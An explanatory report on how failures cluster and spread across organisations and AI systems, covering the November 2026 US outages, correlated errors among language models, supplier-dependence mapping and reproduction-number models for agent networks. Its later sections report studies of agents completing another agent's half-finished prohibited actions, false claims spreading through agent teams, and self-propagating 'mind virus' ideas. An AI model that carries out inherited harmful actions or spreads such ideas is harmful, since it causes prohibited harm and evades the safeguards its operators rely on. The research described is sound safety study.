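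At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) network became unstable at 17 of its 22 en route control centres. Flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". By 15 November the FAA had described a flood of connection attempts and named two suspect sites, including one in Arkansas where its contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router.

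L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). A day later, the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line (AP, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). The accounts differ over who was at fault, but neither mentions a security patch. The FAA also switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers, in case they had the same problem.

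On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Wells Fargo customers also had trouble accessing their money. United Airlines briefly delayed departures that day because of a technology problem it did not explain. By then people were looking for a common cause. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing.

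Apple, Marriott and the NSA all had service disruptions on 17 November. Apple blamed an internal update, while Marriott reported only a technical issue. The NSA said its network had degraded during "scheduled routine maintenance". DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported a possible link to a series of software upgrades. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then named the patching of PHP as the cause. Downdetector flagged 67 US services that day, compared with 16 on a typical day.

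Clayton then told Congress on 18 November that the outages were separate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called each one "distinct" and said they were "different in their causation", according to ABC News. That finding is consistent with everything the organisations have published since. It rules out a coordinated attack much more clearly than it rules out a common pressure, because Clayton also described the outages as "associated with maintenance and technical changes".

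### The patch explanation

By the time Clayton testified, another explanation was spreading. It held that AI tools were finding software flaws much faster, so organisations had to install far more patches, some of which broke things. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. In the same article, supplied by Reuters, security executive Yuval Itzchakov says that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". Senator Mark Warner, quoted in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026), described pressure to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once".

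The explanation fits some of the outages much better than others.

| Failure | Cause given | Evidence that security patching was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Defect in a July update | None so far; Microsoft has not explained the update's purpose |
| FAA | Router and fibre installation | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Press reports of rushed patching at banks, but no public confirmation from the company |
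| Apple | Internal update | None; purpose of the update unknown |
| NSA | Maintenance affecting PHP | Clayton's statement, supported by an unnamed source |

The bank entry rests partly on *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reported that banks linked the outages to patches for flaws found by AI. Even in the NSA case, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) quotes no one who knew whether AI or a person had found the particular flaw.

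Downdetector's counts so far do not support the strongest version of the claim, that the surge raised the failure rate everywhere. Leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in its US and UK data have declined since about 2022, and its 30-day total in mid-November was typical.

As a rough example, suppose security patches used to cause a tenth of large outages, and the number of patches then rose twentyfold while the risk from each stayed the same. Patches would now cause twice as many outages as all causes together did before. The total would be 2.9 times its old level, or about 14 in 30 days instead of five.

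Several things could explain a normal count despite the surge. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so 20 times the fixes need not mean 20 times the installations. Organisations may have become better at testing patches, or may not have installed the new ones yet. Downdetector also misses failures that the public cannot see, including the NSA's. But each explanation weakens the case for a large, general rise in failures.

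### Separate failures with a common driver

Even so, the patch explanation is consistent with the finding that the outages were separate. Each failure can have its own fault while a shared pressure makes all of them more likely, as when several drivers skid on the same icy morning.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each install one risky patch a week, and one patch in 1,000 causes a major outage. There would be one outage a week on average, and five or more in about one week in 270. If each organisation has to install three patches a week, the average rises to three outages, and about one week in five has five or more. The patches may come from different suppliers and contain different bugs, so comparing the failed components would reveal nothing in common. The shared cause, the increase in patching, would show up only in the higher outage rate.

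To test for such a driver, a monitor would need to know about patches that worked as well as those that failed. If organisations recorded every change, its purpose and how much it was tested beforehand, a monitor could calculate outages per 1,000 changes and compare emergency patches with routine ones. If the number of patches rose sharply while the failure rate per patch stayed steady, that would mean volume was the problem. A rising failure rate would suggest that haste was making each patch more dangerous.

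The monitor could also use the exact timing of each outage, checking whether the organisation had installed a security patch in the preceding 48 hours and in the same 48-hour window of each of the four previous weeks. If patches preceded 12 of 20 outages but appeared in only a quarter of the comparison periods, that would be good evidence that patching contributed. Because each organisation is compared with itself, many of the differences between, say, a bank and an airline would not affect the result.

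Organisations that patched heavily should also have had more outages than similar ones that did not. PHP allows a natural comparison because some organisations use it and others don't. The monitor would have to follow both groups from before the October PHP alert and include outages too small to make the news. Companies already have many of these records in their change logs but, as Gioino notes, they disclose outages one at a time if at all, and no US agency publishes a running count.

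## Tracing failures to a shared cause

When a cluster of failures is larger than chance would explain, the next step is to find out whether a single fault caused it. An investigator lists what the failed systems have in common, checks whether unaffected systems share those features, tries to reproduce the failure on the suspected component, and then searches the records of the component's other users for unreported cases.

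The five organisations in the earlier example of lost decimal points all used supplier K's software to read scanned documents, but they probably had other things in common. They may all have used the same cloud service, for example, or handled forms in English. Investigators cannot tell which of these features matters by examining only the failed systems.

### The comparison with unaffected systems

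Suppose the monitor finds 45 other products that read decimal numbers from scanned forms and reported no lost decimal points in March. Nine of them use K.

| | Lost decimal points | No reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uses supplier K | 5 | 9 |
| Uses another supplier | 0 | 36 |

K supplies all five failed products but only a fifth of the others. If the supplier made no difference, the chance that all five failures would fall among K's 14 products would be about 1 in 1,000.

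If 40 of the 45 unaffected products also used K, the column of failed products would look the same, but K would be a popular supplier, and the chance that five products picked at random all used it would rise to 58%.

Comparing software versions can narrow the search. Suppose K released a new version on 2 March, and all five failed products had installed it. Of the nine products that used K's software without a reported failure, seven still ran the old version and two ran the new one. A safeguard may have protected those two, such as a clerk who retypes every figure, or they may have lost decimal points without anyone noticing.

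The unaffected systems have to be ones that could have failed, in organisations that would have noticed and reported a failure. Otherwise, the lack of a reported failure is weak evidence about the component. Features can also occur together. If one reseller installs K's software for every customer and changes its settings, the table cannot show whether the failures come from the reseller or K, but data from a few customers who bought directly from K could. An investigator who compares enough features will also find a match by chance. With 50 irrelevant features, each as common as K, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is as strongly associated with the failures as K is here.

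### Reproducing the failure

An experiment can give stronger evidence than the table. The investigator runs the pharmacy's original scan through K's new version, K's old version and a rival's software, keeping everything else the same. If only the new version drops the decimal point, the investigator puts the old version back into the pharmacy's product to check whether the failure disappears there. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in how the product uses K's software.

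AI systems often respond differently to the same input, so one clean run is weak evidence that a fault is absent. If the fault affects one scan in 200, a test of 100 scans would miss it 61% of the time. It takes about 600 scans to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some faults also appear only under conditions that a test doesn't reproduce, as with the Microsoft defect that froze servers only under heavy load. The supplier should keep a copy of the suspect version, because an unannounced repair would remove the evidence along with the fault.

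### The look-back search

A look-back search checks old records for cases like a newly discovered failure. The definition of a case should describe how the failure happened, not the harm it caused. For example, a case might be any number that lost its decimal point when a scan was converted to text.

K supplies a list of everyone who installed the new version. Each customer reruns its stored scans through the old version and compares the numbers with those on file. This also reveals near misses and errors nobody had noticed. The search should include the two months before the update and a sample of products from other suppliers. Many cases in either group would mean K's update is not the whole explanation.

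Suppose 200 customers have the new version, 120 of them search for cases, and 30 of those who search (25%) find some. Among all 200, the share could be as low as 15%, if none of the other 80 had the fault, or as high as 55%, if all of them did. The investigator should report how many customers searched and how many did not, along with the cases. The register should also mark cases that came from a search, or 30 old failures entered in one week will look like a surge. The same caution applies to the cases that AI developers found in 2026 after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

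### Different suppliers, same mistakes

Products with no supplier in common can still fail together. They may share a part that their makers don't list, such as a free software library. Their AI models may also have the same weakness because developers trained them on similar data in similar ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 71 language models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Wrong answers matched more often when both models were more accurate, even after the researchers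 accounted for shared companies and designs.

The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers usually include a plausible mistake, which would mislead people as well as models, so some of the agreement probably comes from the questions. It is harder to explain this way why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A match this close would give an investigator good reason to ask whether one model derives from the other, or both from a third.

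Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro suggests three possible reasons: overlapping internet data, similar training on human feedback, and similar designs. The study could not separate their effects.

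The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event moves everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people is also rough, because the figure for people comes from earlier research rather than from the same questions.

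### The effective number of independent systems

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If N systems make errors with an average correlation of r between pairs, they are worth about as much as this number of independent systems:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If each system's error has variance v, the average of N systems has error variance v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N, and the average of n independent systems has error variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

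With ten systems and r = 0.68, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. With r = 0.1, it is 10 / 1.9, or about 5.3. Adding more systems raises the effective number, but never above 1 / r.

| Average correlation (r) | Effective number for ten systems | Limit for any number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The two higher correlations come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which reported averages of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. In the main experiment, ten copies of a small Llama model traded on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Using 40 copies made no clear difference.

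More varied groups do only a little better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much human judges disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

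A monitor should therefore be careful with agreement between AI systems. If ten copies of a model check a suspicious document and all approve it, their agreement is closer to one check than to ten. Correlated failures also make the tests for chance in the previous section less reliable, because those tests assume that failures are independent. Systems with a common weakness will sometimes fail in large groups even when nothing new has gone wrong.

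The average correlation between pairs of systems can hide how often all of them fail at once. If three systems each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could fail together a quarter of the time or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from pairwise correlations. Though few, these are the cases an operator who relies on a backup model needs to know about.

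### Why company names are a weak guide

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently. In the results from Kim and colleagues, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and by 2 on the other. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of a model, raised it by 8 points on the leaderboard that recorded designs. These differences are small compared with the average agreement of 42% and 60% on the two leaderboards.

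Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing families may not help much. They used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it accepts a claim. Choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the share that both get wrong is

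p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both models, and if r = 0.26, 8.2% do. If the model from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25%, the shared errors rise to 9.5%, close to the original 9.8%. An operator choosing a backup should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its origin.

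Similarity in how models write may be a better clue to shared failures than which company made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well software could compress two models' answers together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Among 38 models, less similar pairs tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for groups whose members were equally accurate. The study did not test agents, whose errors can compound when their outputs become inputs.

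### Benchmark errors and failures in real use

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, give an investigator good reason not to rule out a shared weakness when two products have different suppliers. But they do not show how often the products will fail together. A hospital's AI scheduler adds its own instructions, data and software to the model it uses, and staff may catch its mistakes. A bank's customers may never send the bank's chatbot the kind of request that confuses the scheduler.

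Some shared errors also come from the tests. A wrong answer key makes every correct model appear to fail on the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit for this problem in a test of rough numerical estimates. The audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, but removing them barely changed the shared errors of the 15 models. The format of a test can also cause shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, though that pattern depended on one small model.

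How strongly failures correlate across models also depends on the behaviour. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) examined which adjectives in a prompt most affected a model's responses. The rankings were almost unrelated between model families, with correlations such as 0.12 and −0.04. A failure caused by one odd word in a prompt may therefore stay within one family, while one caused by a common misconception could affect many.

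Kim and colleagues came closest to real use in a hiring simulation with real CVs. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good recruiters would also agree on rejecting them. But a qualified applicant whom most models underrate would have few places left to apply. The 20 models came from only five companies, so some of the firms also shared a supplier.

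Timing can help separate a shared weakness from a new fault. A weakness acquired in training is always present, so by itself it would produce failures at a steady rate. A sudden cluster requires a change, such as a software update or a new kind of input that exposes the old weakness. To test for a shared weakness, the investigator can run the input that caused the failure through several unrelated models. If most of them also fail, switching suppliers is unlikely to solve the problem.

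### Choosing the level of the cause

The same failure can have several correct explanations. In the scanning example, further inquiry might support any of these.

| Level | Cause | Fix | What the fix would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | K's new version deletes small marks by default | K switches the setting off | Lost decimal points in that version |
| One supplier | K does not test new versions on numbers | K adds the tests | Other number errors in K's later versions |
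| One training method | Several suppliers train on scans with few decimal points | Suppliers add more of them | Lost decimal points in several suppliers' products |
| One commercial pressure | Suppliers skip tests to release products before their rivals | Customers or regulators require the tests | Different faults from different suppliers |

A useful rule is to trace a failure to the level at which a fix would prevent the next case. If the look-back search finds lost decimal points only where K's setting is on, K should switch it off. If rival products lose them too, the investigator has to look at what the suppliers have in common, such as their training data. If each supplier has a different fault but all of them cut testing to meet a deadline, repairing one setting won't prevent the next customer's failure.

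The rule also makes the explanation testable. If K switches the setting off and a product that never used K then loses a decimal point, the explanation was too narrow. An explanation as broad as "competition between AI companies" could fit almost any failure, but it doesn't identify what to repair. It is sensible to start with the narrowest explanation that covers all the known cases, make the repair it points to, and widen it if new cases appear that it doesn't cover.

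People may disagree about which "next case" to prevent. The pharmacy wants no more wrong doses, while a regulator may care more about preventing the next untested release. Both can be right, so a report should state which level of cause it means. The November 2026 outages, for instance, were separate at the component level, but a common pressure may have been behind some of them.

Investigators can test whether a training method causes shared failures, at least in a laboratory. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour responses evaluators prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that the method makes copies of one model err together more often. The experiment compared copies of the same model,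 so it does not show that the method makes different companies' models fail alike.

### Maps of supplier dependence

Tracing goes much faster if someone has already recorded which organisations use which components. Investigators can then see which unaffected systems to compare and whom to ask for a look-back search. Financial regulators have done some of the most detailed work on mapping this use. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, set out a method in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

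The FSB divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mainly cloud services), training data, pre-trained models and applications. It suggests measuring each provider's market share, how many critical services depend on it, how long its customers would need to switch, and how much of the financial sector's assets belong to institutions that rely on outside AI for critical operations. A bank and an insurer might buy applications from different software companies and still depend on the same pre-trained model.

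British surveys show financial firms depending more on outside companies for AI. According to the FSB, outside companies implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported on a newer survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The 53% is a share of high-materiality systems, so it is hard to compare with an older finding that firms rated about 16% of outside AI uses as highly material.

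Central bankers have become more worried about such dependence. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes European Central Bank research that found one technology can expose institutions to the same risk even when they use it for different tasks. If one bank uses a model for credit scoring and another uses the same model to detect fraud, their failures would look unrelated in a register.

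The maps still have large gaps. The FSB collected 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and found little evidence that the authorities examine in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. Most surveys cover financial firms but not the AI providers, and rely on each firm's own view of what is critical. Definitions of AI also differ between countries. A register of contracts would miss many pre-trained models and free software libraries, because firms can often use them without a formal contract.

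A large provider may be more reliable than a small one, so concentration is not in itself evidence of a fault. Using several providers protects against an outage at one, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests it protects much less against a mistake that many models make. The FSB adds that using too many providers can make a firm's systems harder to manage.

A map of one sector also leaves out systems in other sectors. A financial regulator's map might record the model behind the bank's chatbot, but it would not include the hospital's scheduler. The FSB encourages financial authorities to share information with other domestic authorities. But the hospital and the bank are in different countries, so to connect the two failures, authorities would have to exchange the names and versions of the models in use across borders.

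## Estimating whether a failure can spread

A look-back search finds other organisations that use a faulty component. It can miss those that only receive the component's output, such as the ambulance service that acts on the hospital scheduler's false count of free beds. To judge how far such a failure could spread, a monitor has to estimate the reproduction number, or R, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

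### The reproduction number

In epidemiology, as *Why the Spectral Radius?* explains, R describes the start of an outbreak, when everyone is still susceptible, and covers all the new cases that a typical first case causes while it remains infectious. *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* splits it into three factors. For AI agents, these become:

R = contacts per day × chance of adoption per contact × days until correction

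Adoption means the receiving agent accepts the error and acts on it in a way that can pass it on. In a hypothetical company, an agent with a faulty plan hands work to four other agents a day. One in ten of those agents adopts the plan, and staff take two days to notice and correct each affected agent. R is then 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. Halving any one factor halves R, so the company can slow the spread by correcting agents sooner, even if nobody knows where the plan came from.

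When R is below 1, the first failure causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This gives an average of 5 failures at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95, so raising R by less than a fifth quadruples the average number of failures. Individual chains vary widely. If the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 45% of chains at R = 0.8 stop at the first failure and 11% grow to more than ten.

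R does not measure severity or speed, though people often misread it that way, as Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*. At R = 1.5, a single initial failure leads to about 58 new failures, on average, in the tenth round of spread. Ten rounds take ten weeks if each lasts a week, and ten minutes if each lasts a minute.

### Why one contained failure proves little

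Above 1, a chain can grow without limit in theory, but many chains still die out because the first few failures happen to cause no others. Let q be the chance that a chain dies out. For that to happen, every failure caused by the first one must start a chain that also dies out. With Poisson numbers, this means

q = e^(R × (q − 1))

At R = 1.5, q is about 0.42, so about 42% of chains die out by themselves, and 22% never get past the first failure.

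A failure that stayed local is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a monitor considers R = 0.8 and R = 1.5 equally likely, then sees one chain die out. Every chain dies out at R = 0.8, and 42% do at R = 1.5, so the chance that R is 1.5 falls only from 50% to 29%. Four such chains in a row would lower it to about 3%, but only if they were independent and the system had stayed the same. AI suppliers often change their models, and each change may alter R.

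False reassurance is even more likely when a few agents cause most of the spread. If nine in ten affected agents don't pass a failure on and the tenth passes it to 15 others, R is still 1.5, but about 94% of chains die out. A company could see a dozen failures die out before one reached an agent that spreads it widely.

### Estimates from a few early cases

Suppose investigators find that the first five failures directly caused six more. Their estimate of R is 6 / 5 = 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.6. If R is 0.4, a chain averages fewer than two failures, while at 2.6, nine in ten chains keep growing. Even if they traced 50 failures that caused 60 more, the interval would run from 0.9 to 1.5 and still include 1. These intervals assume that the number of new failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, and uneven spreading makes them wider.

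Early data can also be biased. Recent failures may not have finished causing others, which makes R look too low. R looks too high when investigators mistake a shared weakness for transmission, or because they are more likely to hear about failures that spread than about those that didn't. Delamater and colleagues point out that even for diseases, researchers rarely measure R directly, and that modelled values depend on the model's assumptions.

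### Hubs and mixed groups

An average number of contacts can be misleading when some agents have far more than others. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) maps replies among 17,417 accounts on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post alongside humans. The top 10% received nearly half of all replies.

In an invented network with similar inequality, a tenth of the agents have 45 readers each and the rest have five, for an average of nine. If one reader in ten adopts an error, R appears to be 0.9. But if the widely read agents also do half of the reading, they will make up half of the newly affected agents. The average newly affected agent then has 25 readers, and R is 2.5. The increase could be much smaller on Moltbook, where most interactions went only one way, so the most-read agents may not have been the heaviest readers.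 A reply to a post also doesn't show that the agent adopted anything from it.

Agents in different roles can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a failing coordinator misleads two workers on average, while a failing worker misleads 0.3 coordinators. An investigator who saw only the first step would put R at 2. But each coordinator failure leads to an average of only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 coordinator failures two steps later, so chains shrink. The growth factor per step is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. A chain that starts with a coordinator averages 7.5 failures, and one that starts with a worker averages 3.25. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, extends this calculation to any number of agent types.

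### Failures that need more than one push

The reproduction number treats each contact as a separate chance of spread, but some organisations can absorb a first failure and break down only when enough of their partners have failed. The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled this in 2002 with a network in which each member changes state once a certain share of its neighbours has done so. Members with few neighbours can change state after a single failure, and a cascade spreads widely only if enough of these members are connected to one another. Sparse links limit how far a cascade can spread. As links become dense, most members can withstand one failed neighbour, so wide cascades become rarer, but those that do start can reach almost everyone.

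The economists Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia found the same pattern in a 2010 model of bank lending. In a small example, each of ten banks has £4 million of capital to cover losses and has lent £20 million to other banks. If a borrower fails, the lender loses the whole loan, and a bank fails when its losses exceed its capital.

In the first arrangement, the ten banks form two separate groups of five, and each bank lends £5 million to each of the other four in its group. If one bank fails, the other four each lose £5 million, which is more than their capital, so the whole group fails. The other group loses nothing.

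If each bank now spreads its £20 million equally over the other nine, at about £2.2 million each, a single failure doesn't cause any other bank to fail. If two banks fail at once, each of the other eight loses about £4.4 million and fails too.

| Outcome in a year, if each bank has a 1% chance of failing by itself | Two groups of five | All ten linked |
|---|---|---|
| At least five banks fail | 9.6% | 0.4% |
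| All ten banks fail | 0.24% | 0.43% |
| Average number of failures | 0.49 | 0.13 |

The extra links prevent most crises and reduce the average number of failures, but they make total collapse almost twice as likely. The table also assumes that the first failures are independent. If the ten banks relied on the same AI model, two of them could fail together much more often, and the fully linked network would lose much of its advantage.

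AI services can have thresholds too. A hospital that asks three models for a diagnosis and follows the majority will ignore one wrong answer but act on two. An investigator who studied only single failures, in this hospital or the fully linked banks, would estimate R as zero. To find the danger, the investigator would need to know how much each organisation can absorb and who depends on whom.

### How readily agents continue unsafe work

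Wu and colleagues measured one part of R, the chance of adoption. Their experiment had 20 scenarios covering work such as releasing software, handling refunds and managing medical information. Each model received a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or another agent's half-finished attempt at the same prohibited action, along with the instruction "Continue". The researchers counted harm only when the model carried out the prohibited action, which they checked in a protected log.

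| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models did harm more often after inheriting unsafe work than after a direct request, although for Qwen the difference was a single scenario. A model that refuses a harmful instruction may therefore still finish a harmful job that appears to be under way. The most important factor seemed to be whether the inherited work included a complete pending action. When the researchers cut that work short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases that still had a complete action and in none of the other 38.

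Each model ran each scenario once per condition, so zero harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also used a modified model with weaker safeguards to write the unsafe work, so real failures may look different. A harmless outcome did not always mean that the model had detected the problem. After receiving incomplete work, DeepSeek did no harm, but it never completed the task safely because it ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

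If 40% of recipients adopted the unsafe plan, R would exceed 1 only if each affected agent handed the plan to more than 2.5 others, on average, before correction. At 95%, slightly more than one would be enough. But the experiment covered a single handoff. An agent can carry out a harmful action without passing the plan on, and Wu and colleagues did not observe a self-sustaining chain. They say that estimating R would require measuring contacts and recovery in a running group of agents.

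They also argue that making agents less likely to start a failure does not by itself reduce R. Suppose a company's agents start ten failures a day and R is 0.8, which leads to 50 failures in all. Preventing half of the initial failures would cut the total to 25, while halving R to 0.4 would cut it to about 17. The better investment depends on the cost of each, and a company can do both.

### Errors inside a team of agents

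Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked a false claim through teams of agents arranged in four different layouts. They fitted the chance per round that an agent adopts the claim from another agent, and the chance per round that an agent holding the claim drops it. In a decentralised team, these were 37% and 2.5%, so an agent would keep the claim for an average of 40 rounds. In a team with a central hub, they were 67% and zero. By the end, the claim had reached between 82% and 100% of agents, depending on the layout.

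A correction rate of zero makes R infinite, which probably means only that the runs were too short for corrections to show up. Xie and colleagues advise against using R then. They also built a tool that traces each claim to its origin and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It prevented the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

R can also mislead when agents work in a one-way line, each passing its output to the next. An error can never return to an earlier agent, so the long-run growth factor is zero, yet the error may still reach every agent in the line. Following the error step by step works better for this kind of workflow. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same tasks with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They combined these local measurements to predict the change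 in the team's final output.

The predictions ranked different set-ups by sensitivity to error with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that skipped the intermediate steps. The method also identified agents that would benefit from extra evidence. Giving them retrieved documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more text. An operator could use these measurements to find a weak point before a serious failure. But they predict how much the output changes, and a large change does not always make the answer wrong.

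### When more connections help

Teams of agents are useful partly because members can correct one another, so cutting every link between them would remove that benefit. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask when a network can have enough links to be accurate without letting errors multiply.

In their main example, 32 agents answer a question, and each is right 65% of the time by itself. If errors are independent, an agent needs the opinions of 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. The formula for spread is

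R = 0.12 × chance of adoption × number of neighbours

where 0.12 is the exposure through each link before correction. If agents adopt one error in three, 16 neighbours give an R of 0.64, and R stays below 1 up to 24 neighbours. If they adopt two in three, 16 neighbours already give 1.28, so no network meets both goals. In practice, correlated errors would make the vote less accurate and raise the number of neighbours needed, perhaps beyond what any safe network allows.

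The result depends on how agents communicate. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, extra links weaken the existing ones and R stays the same. Simulations also confirmed that R = 1 is not a sharp boundary in a small network. An error reached at least seven of the 32 agents in about 5% of runs at R = 0.64 and 20% at R = 1.2.

Niu and colleagues then gave a false answer to one of six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and counted how many of its immediate neighbours adopted it. With two, four and five neighbours, the averages were 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67, a third in each case. This share followed from the design, because each agent saw reliability scores for its own source and for its neighbour's claim, and always chose the higher. Two of the six possible scores for its own source were lower than the neighbour's. The researchers therefore call the experiment an instruction-following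 test, and it does not show how often agents adopt errors in ordinary work.

It does show why a first-round count above 1 need not mean continued growth. When all six copies were connected, the false answer spread to 1.67 other copies on average in the first round and then stopped, because every copy had already seen it and those that had rejected it did not change their answers.

### Preferences and ideas

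Agents may also pass on habits that are not errors. In *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), three copies of a DeepSeek model with different preferred styles of reasoning judged one another's answers. Each copy then used the winning styles more often. After 20 rounds, the influence of one copy on another ranged from about 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no change in the mix of styles. Only about 1% of the original influence remained after three steps along a chain.

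These figures are hard to distinguish from noise. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the average influence was 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the real judges, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Liu also reports a network value of about 1.4 and describes values above 1 as a cascade. But the calculation gives each agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any influence between agents pushes the result above 1. A network with the coin-flip average on every link would score about 1.27. The reported value of 1.4 is therefore not evidence that R exceeds 1.

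*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that make an agent want to spread them. It tested them in teams of six coding agents and in long chains of agents that met briefly and lost their conversation history between meetings. If an idea passes on with probability p at each meeting, the number of affected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p others, that is, when R is above 1. For example, an idea with a one-in-five chance of passing on needs more than five meetings per affected agent.

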